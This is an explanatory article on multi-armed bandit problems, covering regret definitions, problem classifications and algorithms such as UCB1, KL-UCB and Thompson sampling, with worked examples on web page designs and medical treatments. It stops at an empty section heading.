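# Types of bandit problem (stochastic, Bayesian, contextual, adversarial) and which algorithm fits each

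## How bandit problems are defined and classified

In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown payoffs and, after each choice, learns only what the chosen option paid. The aim is to maximize the total payoff over the whole run. Statisticians, game theorists, operations researchers and computer scientists have all worked on the problem. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, and from the image of a gambler deciding which of several machines to play with each coin.

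William Thompson began the study of bandit problems with a 1933 article motivated by clinical trials, where a doctor has to treat the next patient while evidence on the competing treatments is still coming in. Websites now face much the same problem when choosing advertisements and page layouts, as do shops setting prices and network operators routing packets of data.

### The protocol

The options go by the name of arms. There are K of them, and the number of rounds, T, is the horizon. Each round runs as follows:

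1. The player picks one arm.
2. That arm pays a reward between 0 and 1.
3. The player sees this reward, and nothing of what the other arms would have paid.

The restriction in step 3, bandit feedback, makes the problem hard. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) contrasts it with the feedback available to an investor who buys one stock each morning and can look up the day's change in every stock each evening. The investor has full feedback and never needs to buy a stock just to find out how it does. A shop that sets prices falls between these two cases, because a sale at one price implies that the customer would also have bought at any lower price.

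Suppose a player has two slot machines and 1,000 coins to play, one per round. Machine A pays one coin with probability 0.6 and machine B pays one coin with probability 0.5, but the player knows neither probability. The player tries each machine a few times, then stays with whichever has paid more, tossing a coin if they are tied. With three tries each, the player settles on B about four times in ten, and then loses an average of 0.1 coins per round relative to playing A. Over all 1,000 rounds, the average loss compared with always playing A is about 41 coins. With 50 tries each, the chance of choosing B falls to about 16% and the average loss to about 19 coins. With 250 tries each, the player almost never chooses B, but the average loss rises to about 26 coins, nearly all of it from the 250 trial plays of B.

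This is the tension between exploration (trying arms to learn about them) and exploitation (playing the arm that looks best so far). Fifty tries is a reasonable number here only because the success rates differ by 0.1. If they were 0.9 and 0.1, a handful would be enough. The player doesn't know the difference in advance, so the better algorithms use the rewards received so far to determine how long to keep trying an arm.

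### Regret, expected regret and pseudo-regret

Regret is the usual measure of performance: the reward of always playing the single best arm, minus the reward the player collected. "Best" turns out to be ambiguous. Write xₜ(a) for the reward that arm a would pay in round t, and aₜ for the arm that the player picks in that round. For a single run of the game,

regret = maxₐ Σₜ xₜ(a) − Σₜ xₜ(aₜ).

Both the rewards and the player's choices may be random, so one wants an average, and there are two ways to take it:

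expected regret = E[ maxₐ Σₜ (xₜ(a) − xₜ(aₜ)) ]

pseudo-regret = maxₐ E[ Σₜ (xₜ(a) − xₜ(aₜ)) ]

Expected regret and pseudo-regret differ only in the order of the expectation and the maximum. Expected regret compares the player with the arm that earned the most in a given run, which may change from run to run. For pseudo-regret, the comparison is always with the arm that has the highest average total reward. Slivkins calls these the best arm in hindsight and the best arm in foresight. Pseudo-regret never exceeds expected regret, because the best arm in hindsight earns at least as much as any other arm in every run.

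Where each arm has a fixed mean reward, pseudo-regret takes a convenient form. The gap of an arm, Δ(a), is the best arm's mean minus the mean of arm a. If N(a) is the number of times the player picks arm a, then

pseudo-regret = Σₐ Δ(a) · E[N(a)].

In the slot-machine example, the gap of B is 0.1, so an average loss of 19 means that the player put 190 coins into B on average. An algorithm keeps pseudo-regret low entirely by not playing bad arms too often.

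The term "expected regret" has different meanings in different texts. In the chapter on fixed distributions, Slivkins uses it for what Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in the survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, call pseudo-regret. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi explain that, with fixed reward distributions, good algorithms hold pseudo-regret to a logarithmic function of the horizon T, but one cannot in general prove a bound better than order √T for what they call expected regret.

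Expected regret can exceed pseudo-regret because of luck, as an example from *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows. Suppose every arm is a fair coin that pays 1 for heads. Every arm has a mean of ½, so all gaps are zero and pseudo-regret is zero whatever the player does. With two coins and 10,000 rounds, each coin's total has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 50, and the larger of the two totals averages about 5,028. Every strategy earns 5,000 on average, so expected regret is about 28. Over a million rounds it is about 282. A hundred times as many rounds produces ten times the regret, so expected regret grows in proportion to √T.

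*The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* concludes that √T is the best possible order for expected regret when distributions are fixed. This is true of a guarantee that must cover every such problem, but it is too pessimistic for many individual ones. If one arm is strictly better than all the others, a lemma in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) shows that expected regret and pseudo-regret differ by at most order (log K)/Δ, where Δ is the gap to the runner-up. This bound does not grow with T. The best arm's lead grows in proportion to ΔT, while random variation grows in proportion to √T, so after enough rounds the arm with the highest mean almost always has the highest total. This takes a few hundred rounds for a gap of 0.1 and a couple of million for a gap of 0.001. Over a shorter horizon, two arms separated by the smaller gap are effectively tied.

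*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) also shows that a high-probability bound on pseudo-regret can be converted into a bound on the player's actual regret in a single run. When the player picks the best arm, the player and the benchmark receive the same random reward, so the noise cancels and only rounds with other arms add noise to the regret.

In an adversarial bandit problem, an adversary sets the rewards. An oblivious adversary fixes all of them before the first round. For a fixed table of rewards, the best arm is the same in every replay, so pseudo-regret and expected regret are equal. A pseudo-regret bound that holds for every possible table therefore also bounds expected regret, as *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016) points out for rewards that do not depend on the player's choices.

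An adaptive adversary reacts to what the player has done, which makes the meaning of regret doubtful. Slivkins gives the example of a shop that discounts a new product so that many people buy it, grow to like it and tell their friends, and later customers will pay full price. If the shop's regret is calculated from the demand that actually occurred, always charging full price looks excellent, but much of that demand would not have existed without the discount. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi raise the same problem in general terms but keep the measure, mainly because of its link to game theory, where an equilibrium likewise means that no player gains by deviating provided the others do not react. Slivkins adds that the measure is sound wherever the player's choices barely affect the best arm's total. Both defences seem fair, but neither solves the problem for the shop, because its early prices change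 later demand.

### Three questions behind the four usual names

Introductions to the subject commonly list stochastic, Bayesian, contextual and adversarial bandits. A problem can belong to more than one of these types because they are based on three separate criteria: how the rewards arise, what the player sees before choosing, and what one averages performance over.

The terms "stochastic" and "adversarial" describe how rewards arise. In a stochastic bandit, each arm's rewards are independent draws from one fixed, unknown distribution, while in an adversarial bandit they can be any sequence. Some problems fall between these extremes. Rewards can follow a random process such as a random walk, or an adversary can have limited powers. Slivkins mentions limits on how far an arm's reward can move from one round to the next, how many times it can change, and how much it can change in total. The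 stochastic bandit is also a special case of the adversarial one, in which the adversary draws each arm's rewards independently from a fixed distribution. Any pseudo-regret guarantee that holds against all adversaries therefore holds in the stochastic case too, though it may be much weaker than that case allows.

In a contextual bandit problem, the player observes some features before choosing an arm. For example, the shop may know the customer's device and location before it picks a price. Since no single price is best for everybody, regret compares the player with the best policy, meaning a rule from observed features to arms. The rewards can be stochastic, with a fixed distribution for each combination of features and arm, or arbitrary, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's chapter on the subject treats both. Slivkins's preface calls contextual bandits "a middle ground between IID and adversarial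 bandits" (IID means independent draws from one distribution) because the observed context accounts for all the change in the reward distributions, but this is true only of the stochastic version.

A Bayesian bandit can have the same reward-generating machines as a stochastic one, but it adds a known prior, a probability distribution over the unknown success rates. Algorithms are scored by Bayesian regret, which is the average of the pseudo-regret over that prior. Suppose the prior gives two possibilities equal probability, and an algorithm has a pseudo-regret of 10 under one and 30 under the other. Its Bayesian regret is 20 and its worst-case pseudo-regret is 30. A bound on the worst case is also a bound on the Bayesian regret, but the converse fails because an algorithm can do well on average and still do very badly in an unlikely case.

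These questions are separate, so one problem can belong to several types. For example, a clinic faces a stochastic, contextual and Bayesian problem if it records each patient's age, has a prior from earlier trials, and assumes a fixed response rate for each treatment at each age. But some combinations don't create a new type of problem. If an oblivious adversary draws the whole table of rewards from a distribution that the player knows, the problem is Bayesian, with a prior over reward tables instead of success rates.

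### Two published classifications

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi classify bandit problems only by what they assume about the reward process. They identify three fundamental models (stochastic, adversarial and Markovian) and match each with one successful strategy. In the Markovian model, every arm has a state. Playing an arm gives a reward that depends on its state, which then changes at random, while the states of the other arms don't change. The player can see the states and usually knows the transition probabilities, so there is little to learn and the difficulty is computational.

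Bayesian bandits are a special case of the Markovian model in which the state of each arm is the player's belief about it, provided the prior treats the arms as independent. Suppose an arm is a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and the prior on its success rate is uniform between 0 and 1. After s successes and f failures, the next toss succeeds with probability (s+1)/(s+f+2). The pair (s, f) serves as the state. A success moves it to (s+1, f) and a failure to (s, f+1), and the player knows the probability of each move without knowing the coin's bias. Independence matters because the Markovian model requires that unplayed arms do not change state. If success with one drug also raises the player's opinion of a chemically similar one, playing one arm changes the state of another.

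Slivkins instead lists dimensions along which a bandit model can vary. These include how rewards are generated, whether there are contexts, whether there is a prior, and what extra feedback is available. Others are known structure in the rewards (for example, similar prices sell similarly well), constraints over the whole run, such as limited stock, and decisions with several components, such as a full page of articles. Slivkins treats a prior as an optional feature of any problem, not as a type of reward process. The book does not cover Markovian models.

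Both schemes treat Bayesian bandits correctly. One can fold the prior into the state, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi do, or keep it separate as a way of scoring algorithms, and the problem stays the same. The three-model scheme is more useful for choosing an algorithm because each model comes with a recommended one, but it has no place for contexts, which Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi treat as an extension. Slivkins's dimensions describe a real problem much better, but they don't by themselves show which algorithm to use.

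People who apply bandits seem to prefer classifying problems along several dimensions. In *A Map of Bandits for E-commerce*, written at Amazon, Liu and Li (2021) sort problems by six properties of the reward, one of which is whether it is stochastic or adversarial. Another is delay. For example, a company that offers an N-day free trial does not find out until day N whether the customer will pay. Liu and Li note that their categories can overlap, although in their experience combinations are uncommon. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) likewise distinguishes variants by how they model rewards, represent actions, use context and handle uncertainty over time, but does not list priors separately.

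### Problem classes and algorithms

People also confuse a class of problem with the algorithm they associate with it. The usual example is Thompson sampling, which plays each arm with the posterior probability that it is the best one. It needs a prior to run, but it can be used even where that prior doesn't describe the world accurately.

Thompson sampling is a Bayesian method, but it can also be used on ordinary stochastic bandits. Slivkins describes running it there with a "fake prior", which is a setting of the algorithm rather than an assumption about how the success rates were chosen. With a uniform prior on each arm and rewards of 0 or 1, its pseudo-regret grows no faster than roughly √(KT log T) whatever the true success rates are. This worst-case guarantee holds for particular priors, not for all of them. If a prior gives the true success rates probability zero, for example, no amount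 of data will raise that probability.

An algorithm that uses no prior can also be scored by its average performance over a prior. One example is UCB (upper confidence bound), which plays the arm with the highest plausible mean reward. Whether a problem is a Bayesian bandit is therefore a separate question from whether to use Thompson sampling.

The classification is muddled partly because the classes grew up in different fields. Thompson's 1933 proposal was Bayesian. Herbert Robbins restated the problem in 1952 with independent draws from unknown distributions and no prior, and in 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Robbins introduced upper confidence bounds for analysing regret over long horizons. John Gittins solved the Markovian version in 1979. The adversarial version came from game theory, where Alfredo Baños studied in 1968 how to play an unknown game while seeing only one's own payoffs. According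 to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, it took quite some time before anyone recognised this as a bandit problem. Peter Auer and three co-authors made the connection explicit in work that first appeared in 1995, which they motivated with the example of a casino that rigs its machines.

The pairings of class and algorithm have since become conventional. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) still names UCB for stochastic bandits and Exp3 or regret-matching for adversarial ones. Exp3 is a randomised algorithm that weights arms exponentially by their estimated total reward. For the Markovian model, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi name the Gittins index, a score computed separately for each arm. The player then chooses the arm with the highest score. LinUCB, a common choice for contextual problems, is a form of UCB that assumes mean rewards are linear in the observed features. Each row of the table below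 pairs an assumption with an algorithm claimed to suit it. These claims need testing on concrete cases, especially those where the assumption is false.

| Class | How rewards arise | Seen before choosing | Performance averaged over | Standard algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Independent draws from a fixed, unknown distribution for each arm | Nothing | No prior; worst case over distributions | UCB |
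| Bayesian | As above, with unknown parameters from a known prior | Nothing | The prior | Thompson sampling |
| Markovian | Each arm has a state that moves only when the player picks it | The arms' states | Known transition probabilities | Gittins index |
| Contextual | Usually stochastic given the features, sometimes arbitrary | Features of the round | Usually no prior; worst case | LinUCB |
| Adversarial | Any sequence | Nothing | No prior; worst case over sequences | Exp3 |

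## Page designs with fixed success rates (stochastic rewards)

A website has three designs for its sign-up page. Half of the visitors who see design A sign up, compared with 40% for design B and 30% for design C, but the site's owner doesn't know these rates. Each visitor sees one design and either signs up, for a reward of 1, or leaves, for a reward of 0. This is a stochastic bandit of the simplest kind, with success rates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 that never change and visitors who decide independently of one another. The gap from A's success rate is 0.1 for B and 0.2 for C, so the owner's regret is 0.1 times the expected number of visitors who see B, plus 0.2 times the expected number who see C.

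### A trial period followed by commitment

The player in the slot-machine example tried each machine a fixed number of times and then stayed with one, a method called explore-then-commit. If the owner does the same with N visitors per design, the trial loses 0.3N sign-ups. The probability that the owner then chooses B by mistake is about 8% if N is 100 and about 2% if N is 200. For 10,000 visitors in total, regret is lowest, at about 80, when N is a little under 200.

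As with the slot machines, the best length depends on gaps the owner doesn't know. It also depends on the horizon. With a million visitors, a trial of 200 per design still leads the owner to pick B about 2% of the time, but that mistake now loses up to 100,000 sign-ups, and the average regret is about 2,200.

Slivkins analyses the case in which the gaps are unknown. After N trials of each arm, every sample mean is very probably within about √(log T / N) of the true mean. If the player commits to the wrong arm, its gap can be at most about twice that. Up to constant factors, regret is then at most

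N + T · √(log T / N).

A longer trial raises the first term and lowers the second. Ignoring the logarithm, they balance when N is about T^(2/3), where both are of order T^(2/3). No other fixed trial length has a better worst case. If one arm is much worse than the other, the loss during the trial is of order N. If the gap is about 1/√N, the trial often picks the wrong arm, and the loss afterwards is of order T/√N. At least one of these losses is of order T^(2/3) or more for any N.

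With 10,000 visitors, this rule tests each of the three page designs on 464 of them, for a regret of about 140. With a million visitors, it tests each design on 10,000, for a regret of 3,000. Most of that regret is avoidable, because several hundred visitors per design would have been enough to identify A as the best.

The owner could instead watch the results and stop the trial once one design is clearly ahead. This helps, but testing first and then committing to one design still loses some reward. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, show that for two arms with normally distributed rewards, all such strategies are suboptimal, even when the player knows the gap between the arms' mean rewards.

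Another popular method, ε-greedy, never stops exploring. It plays a random arm with probability ε and the best-looking arm otherwise. According to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, its regret grows only logarithmically if ε shrinks as K/(d²t), where t is the current round and d is smaller than the smallest gap. But performance worsens quickly unless d is close to that gap, so the owner again needs to know its approximate size.

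### UCB1

Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer published UCB1, an algorithm that doesn't need the gaps, in 2002. It is based on Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent rewards between 0 and 1 have mean μ, the probability that their average falls below μ − ε is at most exp(−2nε²). Choosing ε = √(2 ln t / n) makes this probability t⁻⁴. UCB1 adds that margin to each arm's sample mean:

index = sample mean + √(2 ln t / n),

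where n is the number of times the player has picked the arm so far. After trying every arm once, the player always picks the arm with the highest index. An arm can have a high index because it has paid well or because the player has rarely tried it, so the same rule takes care of both exploitation and exploration.

Suppose 1,000 visitors have arrived. A has 325 sign-ups from 650 visitors, B has 92 from 230 and C has 36 from 120, so each sample mean happens to equal the true rate. The indices are 0.646 for A, 0.645 for B and 0.639 for C. The next visitor therefore sees A. This lowers A's index slightly, and B is shown soon afterwards. The indices stay almost equal throughout the run, while the numbers of visitors become increasingly unequal.

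The proof that UCB1 seldom picks a worse arm is short. If the player picks an arm with gap Δ in round t, at least one of three things must be true:

1. The best arm's index is no higher than its true mean.
2. The worse arm's sample mean exceeds its true mean by more than the margin.
3. The player has picked the worse arm fewer than 8 ln T / Δ² times.

To see why, suppose all three statements are false. Then the best arm's index is above its true mean, which equals the worse arm's true mean plus Δ. The worse arm's index is its sample mean plus its margin, and its sample mean is at most one margin above its true mean, so its index is at most two margins above its true mean. Because the third statement is false, that margin is at most Δ/2, so the worse arm's index is at most its true mean plus Δ. The best arm therefore has the higher index, and the player would have picked it instead.

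The first two statements describe bad luck. For a given n, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of each to t⁻⁴. The player doesn't control the value of n in round t, so the proof adds this probability over all t possible values and gets a bound of t⁻³. Over an endless game, the two kinds of bad luck account for fewer than three plays on average. The third statement covers all other plays of the worse arm, of which there are at most about 8 ln T / Δ². Each play of the worse arm adds Δ to the regret, so the arm adds at most 8 ln T / Δ plus a small constant in total.

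The Δ² arises because the error of a sample mean shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many visitors. Each visitor shown the worse page adds half as much regret, so the total regret doubles.

### The Lai–Robbins lower bound and KL-UCB

In their 1985 paper, Lai and Robbins also showed that logarithmic growth is unavoidable. Their theorem applies to any algorithm that does reasonably well on every problem in the class. More precisely, the expected number of plays of each worse arm must grow more slowly than any positive power of T, whatever the success rates are. This condition is needed to exclude algorithms such as "always show A", which has no regret here and a terrible one wherever A is not the best. For success-or-failure rewards, the theorem is

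liminf (regret / ln T) ≥ Σ Δ(a) / kl(μ(a), μ*) as T → ∞,

where the sum is over the worse arms, μ(a) is the success rate of arm a, and μ* is the best success rate. The quantity kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)).

The divergence kl(p, q) measures how quickly data from an arm with success rate p show that the rate isn't q. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between an observation's probability under p and its probability under q. For B, kl(0.4, 0.5) = 0.0201. After 457 visitors to B, the logarithms add up to 9.21 on average, which is ln 10,000, so the data typically favour a rate of 0.4 over 0.5 by about 10,000 to 1. C is easier to rule out because its divergence is 0.0823, so reaching the same odds takes only 112 visitors.

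The proof shows why the odds have to reach T to 1. It compares the first website with a second one that differs only in that B's success rate is slightly above 0.5, which makes B the best design there. Suppose that, on the first website, an algorithm shows B to only half as many visitors as the theorem requires. Its data on B are then only about √T times less probable on the second website, so with a probability of at least about 1/√T it will get similar data there and neglect B in the same way. The loss from neglecting B on the second website is proportional to T, so the expected loss is of order √T, which is more than the theorem's condition allows.

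KL-UCB, an algorithm that attains the lower bound, uses this divergence in its index. The index of an arm is the largest success rate q for which

n · kl(sample mean, q) ≤ ln t,

although some versions add a small term on the right. With the data from the first 1,000 visitors, A's index is 0.57 and B's is 0.52, so KL-UCB would keep showing A for some time where UCB1 is almost ready to return to B. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi cite a proof that the regret of KL-UCB is at most α · ln T times the Lai–Robbins sum, plus a constant, where α is a setting that can be any number above 1. Thompson sampling also attains the bound for success-or-failure rewards.

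For these designs, nearly all the difference between the two indices comes from the smaller amount of exploration. The shape of the divergence matters little because, near a success rate of one half, kl(p, q) is almost equal to 2(p−q)², the quantity in Hoeffding's inequality. The shape matters more for rare events, whose variance is much smaller. For two pages with success rates of 5% and 4%, the divergence would be more than five times as large as 2(p−q)², and an index based on Hoeffding's inequality would need correspondingly more visitors to rule out the worse page.

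### Guarantees and actual performance

The table compares these results for the three designs.

| Regret | 10,000 visitors | 1,000,000 visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Lai–Robbins expression, ln T · Σ Δ/kl | 68 | 102 |
| UCB1, estimated with noise ignored | 150 | 380 |
| Explore-then-commit with N = T^(2/3) | 140 | 3,000 |
| A random design for each visitor | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| UCB1's original guarantee | 1,107 | 1,660 |

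UCB1's upper bound on regret is correct, but for 10,000 visitors it is almost useless to the owner because it is higher than the regret of random play. The bound is lower only after about 11,200 visitors. At a million visitors it is 60 times lower, because from 10,000 to a million the bound grows by half while the regret of random play grows a hundredfold.

UCB1's actual regret can be estimated from its tendency to keep the indices equal. If every sample mean equalled its true rate, the three indices would be equal after 10,000 visitors when about 870 had seen B and 305 had seen C, for a regret of about 150. The proof allows for more than 7,000 visitors to B. Its bound is so loose because it allows for picks of B until B's margin shrinks to half the gap, whereas UCB1 largely stops picking B once the margin is about as large as the gap. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi mention a more careful proof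 that cuts the leading term of the regret bound by a factor of four, to about 276 for 10,000 visitors.

The Lai–Robbins theorem gives the rate at which regret must eventually grow. Its expression is the leading term of a limit as T grows, so 68 is not a minimum for a run of 10,000 visitors. For KL-UCB, the calculation without noise gives about 50. An owner who wants to know an algorithm's regret over a particular horizon would do better to simulate it.

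### The worst case over all gaps

The logarithmic guarantees become useless as Δ approaches zero, because 8 ln T / Δ grows without limit. But playing an arm with a tiny gap in every round adds only ΔT to the regret. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi combine these two bounds to show that UCB's regret is at most order √(KT ln T), whatever the gaps are.

No algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(KT). With two arms whose gap is about 1/√T, even T observations are too few to tell them apart reliably, and choosing the worse arm for much of the run loses about T · 1/√T = √T. The MOSS algorithm (Minimax Optimal Strategy in the Stochastic case) removes the logarithm and attains √(KT) up to a constant factor. Ignoring that constant, √(KT) for three designs is 173 with 10,000 visitors and 1,732 with a million. The hardest gaps are around 0.02 and 0.002 respectively, much smaller than those between A, B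 and C. The √(KT) bound is fairly compared with the worst case of explore-then-commit, which is of order T^(2/3).

### Where the proofs use the assumptions

Explore-then-commit depends most obviously on fixed success rates, because the owner applies the result of the trial to everyone who comes later.

UCB1's proof needs independence for Hoeffding's inequality. It needs a fixed distribution because the index weights the first visitor's response as much as the latest one, and because all three statements compare the data with a single true mean per arm. The proof also treats B's first reward, its second and so on as a list of independent draws that doesn't depend on when the player collects them. This avoids a possible bias in B's sample mean, since the algorithm uses earlier results to decide when to show B. The step would fail if B did better in the evening than in the morning, because the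 timing would then matter.

The Lai–Robbins proof uses both assumptions in the likelihood calculation. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a sum of independent terms with the same mean, so it grows in proportion to the number of visitors who have seen B. KL-UCB's guarantee depends on similar calculations.

The √(KT) lower bound still holds without these assumptions, because stochastic bandits are a special case of adversarial ones. The upper bounds for UCB1 and KL-UCB do not, and UCB can fail badly under shifting payoffs or deliberate tampering.

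### Heavy-tailed rewards

UCB1 needs rewards within a known range, even when they are drawn independently from fixed distributions. Sign-ups satisfy this, but the owner may care about revenue instead, and a few customers may spend thousands of times as much as the rest. With such heavy-tailed rewards, one purchase can greatly change a design's sample mean.

*Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) traces the problem to the sample mean. Suppose the player wants a margin of error that fails only once in 10,000 times. About four standard errors are enough if rewards are normally distributed, but if the player knows only the variance, the usual guarantee for the sample mean (Chebyshev's inequality) requires 100.

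They keep the UCB rule but replace the sample mean with a more robust estimate. One option is a truncated mean, which ignores rewards above a threshold that rises as data accumulate. Another is the median of means, in which the player divides an arm's rewards into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. With suitable block sizes, each average has at most a one-in-four chance of being too high by more than the margin. The median is too high only if at least half of the block averages are, and the probability of this falls exponentially with the number of blocks.

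If rewards have finite variance, either estimate gives regret of order (log T)/Δ per arm, as with bounded rewards. For still heavier tails, Bubeck and colleagues assume that the average of |X|^(1+ε) is at most u for some ε between 0 and 1, where X is a reward. Regret remains logarithmic in T but grows as (1/Δ)^(1/ε). At ε = ½, halving the gap quadruples the regret instead of doubling it. They prove that this dependence is unavoidable, using arms whose reward is usually zero and occasionally large.

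But Robust UCB requires values for ε and u, which describe rare events that a player has hardly any data on. Genalti and Metelli (2026) show in *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* that if the variance is finite but the player has no bound on it, the best possible worst-case rate is about T^(2/3) instead of √T. Explore-then-commit, which was wasteful for sign-ups, attains this rate up to logarithmic factors in a form that uses the median of means. An algorithm with this worst-case rate can't guarantee a better power of T on easy problems either, because it has to keep checking whether an apparently poor arm hides a rare and very large reward.

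In *Visible Tails*, Do and Nguyen (2026) propose a condition on the best arm alone that would restore the better rates. If a set of outcomes is sufficiently rare, with total probability p, a player who has tried the arm about 1/p times has typically seen none of them and so underestimates the mean. The condition requires that, for every such set, the missing part of the mean is at most a constant multiple of the ordinary sampling error in the remaining data. A margin based on the variation the player has seen can then also cover the missing part.

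A design might earn nothing from 999 visitors in 1,000 and $1,000 from the other. Its mean is $1 per visitor, but the ordinary outcomes are all $0, so an algorithm can't detect the rare payoff from them. Do and Nguyen prove that an algorithm whose exploration budget is too small for events that rare has regret that grows as a power of T. If the condition holds, their algorithm matches the rates available to a player who knows ε and u. It requires less advance knowledge of the tails, but it still needs two constants that measure how strongly the condition holds. They show that no algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret on all such problems without those constants.

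### Rare but very large regret

All the guarantees so far concern averages. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, study how regret varies between runs for algorithms that attain the Lai–Robbins bound exactly. For normally distributed rewards and most other continuous ones, the probability that regret exceeds x is roughly 1/x over a range that extends to a constant fraction of T, so within that range, regret is only about ten times less likely to exceed a threshold ten times as large.

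Success-or-failure rewards are less dangerous. For KL-UCB with success rates of 0.5 and 0.4, Fan and Glynn calculate that the probability falls roughly as x^(−1.36), and their simulations match this. Adding C doesn't change the exponent, which depends only on the two best arms.

Large losses nearly always begin with bad luck for the best arm. Suppose A fails with each of its first 18 visitors, which has a probability of one in 262,144, or about 10,000^(−1.36). Even after 10,000 visitors, its KL-UCB index is only 0.40, about B's true success rate, so the algorithm will have shown B to almost everyone and lost nearly 1,000 sign-ups. The algorithm collects very little new data on an arm it rarely shows, so there is little to correct A's early bad luck. Good luck for B would have to continue for thousands of visitors to have the same effect, because the algorithm keeps collecting data on any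 arm it favours.

At these odds, the website's owner has little to worry about, but small errors in the model can make the problem much worse. Fan and Glynn consider a KL-UCB algorithm designed for normally distributed rewards with a given variance. If the true variance is twice the assumed variance, the tail of the regret distribution falls only as x^(−½), and expected regret grows at least roughly as fast as √T instead of log T.

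Dependence between rewards has a similar effect. In one of the paper's examples, the best arm succeeds 80% of the time and its closest rival 70%. With independent rewards, the exponent is −1.34. If the best arm instead succeeds 87.5% of the time after a success and 50% of the time after a failure, its long-run rate is still 80%, but the exponent rises to −0.58. Any exponent above −1 rules out logarithmic expected regret. A website could easily have such streaks, for instance if visitors arrive in groups from the same link.

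Panda and Agrawal (2026) extend the analysis to rewards that don't belong to a simple parametric family in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*. They find the exact tail exponent for a version of KL-UCB when rewards can take only a known, finite set of values. For bounded rewards in general, they show that the tail is no heavier than about 1/x and that these rewards lack the property that forces exactly 1/x in the continuous families. The exact exponent for bounded rewards is still unknown.

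The remedy is to explore more. Fan and Glynn replace ln t in the KL-UCB index with roughly (1+b) ln t, where b is a positive number the user chooses. In a correctly specified model, this multiplies both the tail exponent and the leading term of expected regret by 1+b. With b = 1, A would have to fail with its first 36 visitors instead of 18, which has a probability of about one in 69 billion, but the leading term of expected regret for 10,000 visitors rises from 68 to 136. Fan and Glynn prove that any algorithm with the lighter tail on every problem must have the higher expected regret. For normally distributed rewards, the change also keeps regret logarithmic if the true variance is up to 1+b times the assumed one.

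Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi cite results showing that an algorithm given the horizon in advance can improve on these power-law tails by making large deviations exponentially unlikely, which is essentially impossible without the horizon.

UCB1 looks better from this point of view. Near a success rate of one half, its index involves about four times as much exploration as KL-UCB's, which is why its regret is higher in the table. But A would have to fail with about 115 visitors in a row, instead of 18, for its UCB1 index after 10,000 visitors to fall to 0.4. An owner who trusts the model should prefer KL-UCB, but one who suspects streaks or other dependence between visitors has good reason to accept some of the extra exploration.

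## Two medical treatments and a prior belief (Bayesian rewards)

A doctor has two treatments for the same disease. Treatment A has cured three of four patients, and treatment B has cured one of two. In a 1933 article, Thompson asked how likely it is, on evidence like this, that one treatment has a higher success rate than the other. Thompson proposed using the answer to decide how many later patients should get each treatment.

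### Prior and posterior

UCB1 and KL-UCB treat the success rates as fixed unknown numbers, so they can't be used to answer Thompson's question of how probable it is that B is better. That probability is defined only if the rates themselves have a probability distribution, so the doctor needs a prior over the possible pairs of success rates. The doctor then uses Bayes' rule to get a posterior, multiplying the prior probability of each pair by the probability of the observed results at those rates and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.

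Beta distributions make the update easy to compute. If θ is the success rate, Beta(α, β) has a density proportional to θ^(α−1) · (1−θ)^(β−1) and a mean of α/(α+β). A cure multiplies the density by θ, which raises α by one, and a failure multiplies it by 1−θ, which raises β by one. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution, so a doctor who starts from uniform priors now has Beta(4, 2) for A, with a mean of 2/3, and Beta(2, 2) for B, with a mean of 1/2.

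To find the probability that B is better, take each possible rate a for treatment A, and multiply its posterior density by the probability that B's rate is higher than a:

P(B is better) = ∫₀¹ 20a³(1−a) · (1 − 3a² + 2a³) da = 2/7.

### Choosing by the probability of being best

Thompson sampling gives the next patient B with probability 2/7, or about 29%, and A otherwise. The doctor can do this without working out the integral, by drawing one random success rate from each posterior and giving the treatment with the higher draw. This works because B's draw is higher with probability 2/7.

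Thompson sampling chooses each treatment with the probability that it is the better one, which is different from choosing treatments in proportion to their estimated success rates. With estimates of 2/3 and 1/2, the proportional rule would give B to 43% of patients. The difference grows as data accumulate. With ten times as many patients and the same proportions of cures, the probability that B is better falls to about 3%, while the proportional rule still gives B to about 40% of patients. If the true rates were 0.75 and 0.5, the proportional rule would go on losing an average of 0.1 cures per patient indefinitely, while Thompson sampling would almost stop using B.

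Thompson sampling keeps exploring while the posteriors overlap. A treatment tried on few patients has a wide posterior, which sometimes produces a high draw even when its mean is low. The width of the posterior encourages exploration, as the margin does in UCB1. If the seventh patient gets B, the probability that B is better rises from 29% to 40% if the patient recovers and falls to 17% if the treatment fails.

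### Bayesian regret and what it hides

Bayesian regret is the pseudo-regret averaged over the prior, so it can be low even when regret is very high in an unlikely situation. For example, if Bayesian regret is 15, regret in a situation with a prior probability of 1% could be as high as 15/0.01, or 1,500.

The average also assumes the prior is correct, as Che-Yu Liu and Lihong Li point out in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (2015). In the extreme case, if a doctor is certain from the start that A is better and gives it to everyone, the Bayesian regret is zero even if B is the better treatment.

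### The information ratio

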